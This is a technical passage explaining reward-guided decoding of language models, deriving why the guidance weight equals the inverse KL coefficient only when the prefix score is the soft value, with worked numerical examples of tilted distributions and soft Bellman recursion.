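# Guidance weight as the inverse KL coefficient in reward-guided decoding of language models

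## Background: sampling, reward models, KL divergence and guided decoding

Reward-guided decoding methods control a language model's output during generation, without changing the model's parameters. At each step, a separate scoring function rates the possible next pieces of text, and the decoder multiplies each rating by a guidance weight $w$ and adds the result to that piece's log-probability. At $w = 0$ the ratings have no effect, and at very large $w$ they determine almost every choice.

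Reinforcement learning uses a related number, the KL coefficient $\beta$, which sets how heavily training penalizes the model for moving away from the original. For one kind of rating, $w$ equals $1/\beta$ exactly, but for most ratings in use the relation is looser.

### From logits to whole responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input is a prefix: the prompt $x$ plus the part of the response written so far, $y_{<t}$. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary the network computes a real number $u_v$, the token's logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives probabilities that add to one:

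$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{u_{v'}}}$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, the frozen language model that the decoder steers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Guided decoding depends on the fact that adding a constant $c$ to one word's logit multiplies that word's odds against each of the others by $e^c$. Adding the same constant to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

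The decoder still has to pick a token. It can always take the most probable one, but the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A temperature $\tau$ adjusts the draw by dividing every logit by $\tau$ before the softmax. In the toy case a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 leaves the four words nearly equal. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, however. For "the" to overtake "all", information from outside the model has to enter the sum. (The temperature is 1 in everything that follows unless the text gives another value.)

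The chosen token joins the prefix and the process repeats until the model produces an end-of-sequence token. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the end-of-sequence token included:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model picks "all" with probability 0.44 and then "the" with probability 0.77, the pair has probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, here −0.82 plus −0.26, which is much easier to work with when a response has hundreds of tokens.

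### Reward models

The outside information usually comes from a reward model, a function that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$ for the quality of the response. The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, though Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, also counts hand-written rules as reward models.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to train a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training fits the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ so that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of 1 between the scores predicts a 73% preference, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. Doubling every score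 doubles the gaps, which in a guided decoder has the same effect as doubling the guidance weight $w$.

A standard reward model scores a finished response using the network's internal state at the last token, usually the end-of-sequence token. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) accordingly define the reward as zero at every token before the end of the sequence and $r(x,y)$ at the end. Lambert lists two exceptions, both used mainly for reasoning tasks: outcome reward models, which estimate at each token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning.

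A decoder must choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so it needs a prefix score, meaning any number assigned to a partial response to guide the choice of the next token. A reward model trained on complete responses will also return a number for a partial one, but its training does not determine what that number should mean.

### KL divergence

Steering a model towards reward moves it away from what it learned in earlier training, and the usual measure of the movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered model $\pi$ and the base model it is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, over responses drawn from the steered model:

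$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a probability ratio of $e$, about 2.7.

Suppose that only two responses are possible, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the steered model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The divergence is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5)$, or $0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$ nats. A steered model that always produced A would have a divergence of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, the maximum for this base model. Swapping the roles of the two models in the first example gives 0.223 instead of 0.193, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a true distance. As Lambert points out, the order used here heavily penalizes a steered model that often produces text that is improbable under the base model. For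 example, if the base probability of A were 0.01 and steering raised it to 0.5, the divergence would be 1.61 nats.

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but the divergence splits into pieces that a computer can handle. By the chain rule, the log-ratio for a whole response is a sum of log-ratios for its tokens. Now average over responses drawn from $\pi$. At position $t$, hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token alone. The result is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives

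$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The prefixes have to come from the steered model. In a two-token example, the base model gives A and B probability 0.5 each at both positions. The steered model gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2 for the first token. It matches the base model after an A, and uses 0.8 and 0.2 again after a B. The first token contributes 0.193 nats to the KL divergence. The second contributes 0.193 nats only after a B, which the steered model produces a fifth of the time, so the total is $0.193 + 0.2 \times 0.193 = 0.231$ nats. Weighting the second term by the base model's frequency of B would incorrectly give 0.289.

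*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the identity to estimate the divergence. The simple approach samples responses from the steered model and averages their log-ratios. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, and a small sample can make it negative, although KL divergence never is. The paper's method samples responses in the same way but computes the exact next-token divergence at every position and adds these up. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, both methods gave an estimate of 6.76, and the exact next-token sums cut the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate from 0.16 to 0.11.

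Because the divergence is summed over tokens, small changes accumulate quickly. A steered model that averages 0.02 nats per token, a shift hardly visible at any single step, diverges from the base model by 6 nats after 300 tokens. That is substantial, given that Mudgal and colleagues compare models only at values below 10 because they consider models beyond that point to show clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

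### The guided-decoding rule

Most token-level methods share one formula. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, state it in the form used here. For each candidate token, the decoder appends the token to the prefix, scores the extended prefix, multiplies the score by $w$ and adds the product to the token's log-probability. With $s$ for the prefix score, the next-token distribution is

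$$\pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \exp\big(w \, s(x, y_{\le t})\big)}{Z(x, y_{<t})}$$

The denominator $Z$ is the local normalizer, the sum of the numerator over all candidate tokens. Dividing by it makes the probabilities at this prefix add to one, and its value differs from prefix to prefix. The division also cancels any constant added to the scores of all the candidates at one step, so only the differences between scores matter. If one token scores $d$ higher than another, the rule multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{wd}$.

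In the four-word example, let the score be 1 for "the" and 0 for the other words. The rule then gives these probabilities:

| $w$ | all | the | your | that | KL from base at this step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 1.03 |

Raising the guidance weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.24 to the average score and 0.12 nats to the KL divergence. Raising it from 2 to 5 adds 0.20 to the score and 0.60 nats to the divergence.

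Methods differ mainly in how they compute $s$. Mudgal and colleagues train a separate network to predict the finished response's reward from a prefix. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) sums the log-probabilities that a second, smaller model assigns to the tokens.

### Why steer at decoding time

The alternative to guided decoding is to train the model on the reward. The trained model takes less compute to run, but its reward is fixed, and Chittepu and colleagues note that a developer may have to repeat the training for each application, group of users or change in safety requirements. Sometimes training the model isn't possible. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* gives the example of a team that can fine-tune a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters but not one of 70 billion, and can use the small model to steer the large one.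 With guided decoding, a developer can also change $w$ from one request to the next.

Guided decoding requires extra computation for every token, according to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), and it can also produce worse responses. Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using separate models to rate helpfulness and harmlessness. All the token-level methods they tried were less helpful than the unsteered model, though more harmless. Best-of-n, which draws $n$ complete responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, did best among the methods that don't change the model's parameters. Safe-RLHF, a fully trained model, did best overall.

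### What the weight means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model on a reward, looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the increase in expected reward needed to offset each additional nat of divergence. With $\beta = 0.1$, a change that adds 2 nats is worth making only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.2.

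The product of $w$ and the score is added to a log-probability, so if the score is in units of reward, $w$ is in nats per unit of reward. Since $\beta$ is in units of reward per nat, the units are consistent with $w = 1/\beta$, but they do not establish it. The coefficient $\beta$ governs one trade-off over whole responses, whereas $w$ acts on one token at a time, with the normalizer recomputed at every step. The training objective has a known closed-form optimum over whole responses, but Chittepu and colleagues point out that computing next-token probabilities from it requires an intractable sum over every possible continuation, and that the token-level methods in use do not reproduce those probabilities. Depending on the score it uses, a decoder running at $w = 10$ may therefore behave like an ideally trained model with $\beta = 0.1$, or quite differently.

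### Notation

From here on, $w$ is the guidance weight, which multiplies the score, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, which multiplies the divergence. Notation varies in the literature. Chittepu and colleagues use $w$ and $\beta$ as we do, but *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the divergence by $1/\beta$, so its $\beta$ is the inverse of the KL coefficient. The meaning of $\lambda$ varies even more. Mudgal and colleagues multiply the reward by it, which makes it a weight; Lambert multiplies the KL penalty by it, which makes it a coefficient; and Chittepu and colleagues use it to set how heavily harmful content is penalized. Some authors use $\eta$ for the coefficient and others for its inverse.

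A KL coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to a guidance weight of 10, so reading it as a weight of 0.1 gives an error of a factor of a hundred. The letter used in a formula doesn't show which quantity is meant. The symbol is a guidance weight if it multiplies the reward, and a KL coefficient if it multiplies the divergence.

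## The reweighted distribution that solves the KL-penalized problem

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, and the guidance weight appears in it. For a single prompt $x$, write the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With $\beta = 0$, the best model always produces the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. For any positive $\beta$, the maximizer spreads its probability over many responses:

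$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{w\, r(x,y)}}{Z_w(x)}, \qquad Z_w(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{w\, r(x,y)}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The solution to the KL-penalized problem is the tilted distribution, also called the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. The probability of each whole response is its base probability times $e^{wr}$, divided by the normalizer $Z$. As with token scores, adding a constant to every reward does not change the distribution. A response that the base model cannot produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

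The tilt changes the odds between whole responses in the same way that the guided-decoding rule changes the odds between tokens. Suppose the base model is 100 times more likely to write one response than another, and the rarer response has a reward higher by 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the tilt multiplies the rarer response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which makes it about 220 times more likely than the other.

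### Proof and the shortfall identity

Since $w = 1/\beta$, the reward equals $\beta \log e^{w r(x,y)}$. Substituting this into the objective puts both terms under one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{w\, r(x,y)}}\right]$$

By the definition of the tilted distribution, the denominator is $Z_w(x)\, \pi_w(y \mid x)$. The normalizer doesn't depend on $y$, so it comes out of the average:

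$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z_w(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_w$ is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is $\beta \log Z_w(x)$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) instead uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and derives uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

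The proof needs $Z$ to be finite. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that this always holds when the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper bound. Otherwise, $Z$ can be infinite. For example, suppose a base model continues with probability 0.9 after each token, with no limit on length, and the reward is 0.2 per token. When $w$ is above about 0.53, each additional token increases the factor from the reward by $e^{0.2w}$, which more than offsets the 0.9 probability of continuing, so $Z$ is infinite and the objective has no maximizer. Capping the response length makes $Z$ finite.

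Subtracting $J(\pi)$ from the maximum gives the shortfall identity:

$$J(\pi_w) - J(\pi) = \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w)$$

Any decoder falls short of the optimum by $\beta$ times the KL divergence from its distribution to the tilted distribution $\pi_w$. This differs from the divergence in the penalty, which is measured to the base model. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, conclude from this identity that maximizing the objective and sampling approximately from $\pi_w$ are the same task. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves the identity averaged over prompts.

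A developer needs $Z$ to measure one decoder's shortfall but can compare two decoders without it. The difference between their shortfalls is the difference between their values of $J$, which the developer can estimate from sampled rewards and log-ratios.

A decoder can come close to the optimal objective and still lose much of the variety in $\pi_w$. Suppose a decoder keeps the relative probabilities of $\pi_w$ on a set of responses that holds half of $\pi_w$'s probability, and never produces the rest. Its KL divergence from $\pi_w$ is $\ln 2$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ its objective is only about 0.07 below the optimum.

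### An example with three responses

Suppose the base model produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At $w = 1$ the numerators are 0.70, $0.25e = 0.68$ and $0.05e^2 = 0.37$. Their sum is $Z = 1.75$, and dividing each numerator by $Z$ gives the second row of the table.

| $w$ | $\beta$ | A | B | C | $Z$ | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
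|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.75 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 5.28 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 25.9 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | <0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1,139 | 1.97 | 2.79 |

As $w$ grows, the probability of B first rises as A's falls, then falls as C's rises. The model approaches one that always answers C, and the KL divergence approaches $\ln(1/0.05) = \ln 20$, or about 3.00 nats.

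At $\beta = 1$ the highest attainable value of the objective is $\ln 1.75 = 0.56$. The unsteered base model scores 0.35, which is 0.21 below the optimum. A model that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but has a divergence penalty of 3.00, so it scores 1.56 below the optimum. Best-of-n with $n = 3$ has a mean reward of 0.80 and a divergence of 0.28 nats, so it is only about 0.04 below. The ranking depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1/3$ the model that always answers C is only 0.08 below the optimum, because the penalty for its divergence is a third as large.

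Dymetman also proves that the tilted distribution has a smaller divergence from the base than any other distribution with the same mean reward. For instance, moving probability directly from A to C until the mean reward is 0.81 gives a divergence of 0.30 nats, compared with 0.25 for the tilted distribution.

### A limit on the divergence instead of a penalty

Some formulations set a maximum divergence $\Delta$ and look for the highest expected reward within it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the solution is again a tilted distribution, with the weight that makes its KL divergence equal to $\Delta$. Their proof attaches a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to the limit and maximizes

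$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \Delta\big)$$

The term $\lambda\Delta$ is constant, so dropping it leaves the penalized objective with $\beta = \lambda$. The KL coefficient is therefore the Lagrange multiplier for the KL limit $\Delta$. In the example, a limit of 0.25 nats corresponds to $\beta = 1$, a limit of 1 nat to $\beta \approx 0.53$, and a limit of 2 nats to $\beta = 1/3$. A limit above $\ln 20$ has no effect because even a model that always answers C stays within it, so no finite guidance weight corresponds to such a limit.

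Yang and colleagues also bound how far a nearly optimal model can be from the tilted distribution. If a model stays within the limit and its expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, its divergence from $\pi_w$ is at most $w\epsilon$. At $w = 10$, a model whose expected reward is 0.01 below the best possible is within 0.1 nats of the tilted distribution. Two methods that achieve nearly optimal reward under the same limit must therefore produce similar text, although the guarantee weakens as the weight rises.

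So far the limit has applied to each prompt separately, so each prompt has its own $\beta$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, instead limits the average divergence over prompts. This problem has one constraint and therefore one multiplier, so every prompt shares the same $\beta$.

Suppose a second, equally common prompt has the same base probabilities but rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. With $\beta = 1$ for both prompts, the divergence is 0.25 nats on the first and 0.05 on the second, an average of 0.15, and the average reward is 0.543. If each prompt has its own limit of 0.15 nats, the average reward falls to 0.525. The shared coefficient does better because it allows more divergence on the first prompt, where each nat increases the reward more.

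A decoder that samples from the tilted distribution with one fixed $w$ therefore solves the version of the problem that limits the average divergence across prompts. Its divergence will vary from prompt to prompt, and a developer who wants the same divergence everywhere has to set $w$ separately for each prompt.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalizes. Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution $\pi_w$ as a posterior, with the base model as the prior and $e^{wr}$ as the likelihood.

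If the reward is never positive, $e^{r}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that a response is acceptable. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At $w = 1$, the tilted distribution is then the base model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. At $w = 2$, the likelihood is squared, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive.

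Subtracting 2 from every reward puts the three-response example in this form and leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. At $w = 1$, the acceptance probabilities are 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. Rejection sampling draws responses from the base model and keeps each with its acceptance probability, which yields exact samples from $\pi_w$.

The analogy is looser for an ordinary reward model, because its scores are not log-probabilities of any event. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore calls $e^{wr}$ a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalized Bayes update. Bayes' rule doesn't determine $w$, which sets how much a unit of reward counts as evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on choosing such settings.

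The Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. KL-penalized training approximates the target by variational inference, searching the distributions a network can represent for one with a small divergence from $\pi_w$. Decoding-time methods try to sample from the same target. When a steered model produces bad text, the reward or the weight may have made the target wrong, or the model may be approximating a good target poorly.

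### Origins in control theory

The formula predates its use with language models. Dymetman traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, in which actions carry a KL penalty. Ziebart derived the same form in 2010 for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. This is the special case where the base distribution is uniform, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over $k$ options is $\ln k$ minus the entropy, so penalizing divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered these results independently.

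*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) presents the general framework, known as control as inference. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference if the effects of actions are deterministic, and to variational inference if they are random. Text generation is the deterministic case, because appending a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix.

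### Why the normalizer is out of reach

$Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of just 20 tokens, and the reward model would have to score each one. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) calls the sum intractable for this reason.

$Z$ is easier to compute for simpler models. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) analyzes models in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the reward is a sum of terms for adjacent steps. For these models, $Z$ can be computed by repeatedly multiplying by one matrix that has a row and a column for each context. A modern language model conditions on its whole prefix, and a reward model scores the whole response, so the matrix would need a row for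 every possible prefix.

$Z$ is also the base model's average of $e^{wr}$, so it can be estimated from samples, but rare responses with high rewards dominate the average. In the three-response example at $w = 5$, C contributes 97% of $Z$, yet ten draws from the base model miss it 60% of the time. An estimate from draws that miss C can't exceed 148, while the true value is 1,139.

Some methods avoid computing $Z$. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues draw complete responses, weight each one by $e^{wr}$ and divide by the sum of the weights in the sample, so that $Z$ cancels. They then choose a final answer from the weighted sample by a form of voting. The weighted averages converge to those under $\pi_w$ as the number of draws grows, but a small sample may contain none of the responses that are likely under $\pi_w$.

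Rejection sampling doesn't need $Z$ either, if the highest possible reward is known, but it discards many complete responses. In the example, it takes an average of 4.2 draws per accepted response at $w = 1$ and 15.6 at $w = 3$. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the number of draws needed grows with the largest ratio of $\pi_w$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over all responses, and that this ratio can be exponential in the length. If the base model samples each of 20 tokens by a fair coin flip, and the reward is so concentrated on one sequence that the target almost always produces it, rejection sampling would need about a million complete responses to get one accepted.

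Sampling token by token can take far less computation. At each of the 20 positions, the target at most doubles a token's base probability, so a sampler with access to the target's next-token probabilities would need about two proposals per position, or 40 in all. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that an algorithm without any score for partial responses can't do much better in general than rejection sampling on complete ones. To sample from $\pi_w$ efficiently, a decoder therefore needs a prefix score that accounts for the rewards of all possible continuations.

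## The prefix score that makes the weight exactly 1/beta

The tilted distribution gives a probability to every whole response, so it also determines the probability of every next token. The probability that a response drawn from it begins with the prefix $y_{\le t}$ is the sum over all responses with that beginning:

$$\pi_w(y_{\le t} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)\, M_w(x, y_{\le t})}{Z_w(x)}, \qquad M_w(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{w\, r(x,y)} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

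Here $M_w$ is the average of $e^{wr}$ over the base model's completions of the prefix. Before the first token it equals $Z_w(x)$, and for a finished response it equals $e^{w r(x,y)}$. Dividing the probability of a prefix by that of the prefix one token shorter gives the next-token probability, and $Z_w$ cancels:

$$\pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{M_w(x, y_{\le t})}{M_w(x, y_{<t})}$$

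The average is over completions sampled from the base model, even though later tokens will also be drawn from the tilted model. Decoding with $M_w$ therefore doesn't require predicting how the tilt will change those tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove the identity with any non-negative function of the response in place of $e^{wr}$, so it also applies to pass-or-fail rewards.

### The soft value

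The guided-decoding rule multiplies a token's base probability by $e^{ws}$. To reproduce the formula above, the score has to satisfy $e^{ws} = M_w$. Solving for it gives the soft value:

$$V_w(x, y_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{w} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{w\, r(x,y)} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

A decoder that uses $V_w$ as its score and $w$ as its weight samples the tilted distribution exactly, so at $w = 10$ it samples from the optimal model for $\beta = 0.1$. The local normalizer at each prefix is $e^{wV_w}$, evaluated at that prefix.

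Suppose half of the base model's completions of a prefix have reward 1 and half have reward 0. The average reward is 0.5, while the soft value is 0.62 at $w = 1$ and 0.93 at $w = 10$. In general, the soft value lies between the average reward and the highest reward the base model can still reach. It approaches the average as $w$ goes to zero and the highest reward as $w$ grows.

The prefix score exceeds the average because it is the best attainable value of the KL-penalized objective from that prefix onward, and a steered model can favor the better completions. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) derives that the gap is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model's distribution over completions to the tilted one, with the base model's distribution as the first argument. In the example at $w = 1$, this divergence is 0.12 nats, which accounts for the difference between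 0.5 and 0.62.

The soft value at the prompt is $\beta \log Z_w(x)$. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), which describes a method for searching over partial responses, uses the same relation at every prefix, with a separate normalizer for each prefix.

### The soft Bellman recursion

Reinforcement learning has a general method for computing such values, which works backwards from the end. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, start from it. In a state $s$ the model takes an action $a$, and the environment then produces a next state $s'$, possibly at random. When the only reward comes at the end, the soft Bellman equations are

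$$Q_w(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V_w(s')\right], \qquad V_w(s) = \frac{1}{w} \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{w\, Q_w(s,a)}$$

and $V_w$ equals the reward in a final state. An ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions, which the second equation replaces with a smoother function that approaches the maximum as $w$ grows.

For a language model the state is a prefix and the action is a token. Since text generation is deterministic, the expectation over $s'$ has a single term, and $Q_w$ is just the soft value of the extended prefix. Multiplying the second equation by $w$ and exponentiating both sides gives

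$$e^{w V_w(x, y_{<t})} = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{w V_w(x, y_{<t}, v)}$$

The equation no longer contains logarithms, and each value of $e^{wV}$ is a plain average of the values one token later. Applying the equation repeatedly to the terms on the right, until the end of the response, gives a single average of $e^{wr}$ over complete responses. This is Theorem 2.2 of Zhou and colleagues, who credit it to earlier work. A developer can therefore estimate soft values from finished responses and their rewards. Methods that rely on the recursion usually train a network partly on its own predictions for the next state, which is often unstable.

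The shortcut fails when the environment is random. Zhang gives an example in which the model has only one possible action, after which a fair coin sets the reward to 0 or 1. No model can change the outcome, so the correct value is 0.5 at every $w$. The recursion gives this value because it averages over the coin before exponentiating. The shortcut, which uses a single average of $e^{wr}$, gives 0.62 at $w = 1$. This corresponds to raising the probability of a reward of 1 from 0.50 to 0.73, which would require control over the coin. The two calculations agree in plain text generation but can differ when a model calls outside tools with unpredictable outputs.

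### A two-branch tree

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the soft value with a small tree in which the first token leads to a left or right branch. Every response on the left has a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the base model chooses each branch with probability 0.5.

The soft value of the left branch is 0.1 at every $w$, because its reward never varies. The soft value of the right branch is $\frac{1}{w}\log(0.05\,e^w + 0.95)$, and the exact probability of going right is

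$$\pi_w(\text{right}) = \frac{0.05\, e^{w} + 0.95}{0.05\, e^{w} + 0.95 + e^{0.1 w}}$$

| $w$ | $\beta$ | Soft value, left | Soft value, right | Probability of right | Probability of reward 1 after right | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.496 | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.835 | 0.887 | 0.757 | 2.17 |
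| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.9975 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 3.65 |

(The soft values in the first row are the limits as $w$ goes to zero.)

With a small weight, the decoder is slightly more likely to take the left branch, which has the higher average reward. The probability of going right falls to about 0.495 near $w = 0.75$ and then rises, and right becomes the more likely branch near $w = 1.37$, or $\beta = 0.73$. Beyond that point, the divergence penalty is low enough for the decoder to go right and then pick out the rare good completion. A decoder that scored each branch by its average reward would be more likely to go left at every positive weight.

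### The score changes with the weight

Since $V_w$ depends on $w$, a developer who wants a smaller $\beta$ has to recompute the scores as well as raise the multiplier. Suppose a decoder stores the soft values for $w = 1$, which are 0.10 for the left branch and 0.08 for the right, and then runs at a weight of 10. It takes the right branch with probability 0.46, whereas the exact probability for $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.9975. Raising the weight further makes the choice worse, because the left branch has the higher stored score. Even if the decoder uses the true rewards for the last token, its mean reward is 0.51, compared with 0.997 for the exact decoder.

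The opposite mismatch also causes errors. With the soft values for $w = 10$ and a weight of 1, the decoder goes right with probability 0.65 instead of 0.496. These values are calculated as if later steps will steer strongly towards the reward of 1, but with a weight of 1 those steps do not.

### A test of exactness for any score

Let $s$ be any prefix score that equals the reward on finished responses. To see what distribution it produces, compare the score of each prefix with the scores one token later, and define

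$$G(x, y_{<t}) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\big(w\,[s(x, y_{<t}, v) - s(x, y_{<t})]\big)$$

This is the base model's average of $e^{w \Delta s}$, where $\Delta s$ is the next change in the score. The local normalizer at the prefix equals $e^{w s(x, y_{<t})}\, G(x, y_{<t})$. Multiplying the next-token probabilities over a whole response, the factor $e^{ws}$ from each token cancels against the normalizer of the following step. Only the first and last scores remain:

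$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{w\, r(x,y)}}{e^{w\, s(x)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} G(x, y_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the same as in the tilted distribution, so the decoder is exact if and only if the product of the $G$ factors is the same for every response the base model can produce. If the product is constant, the denominator must equal $Z_w(x)$, because both distributions sum to one. Zhang derives this condition for the case where the score is the expected reward.

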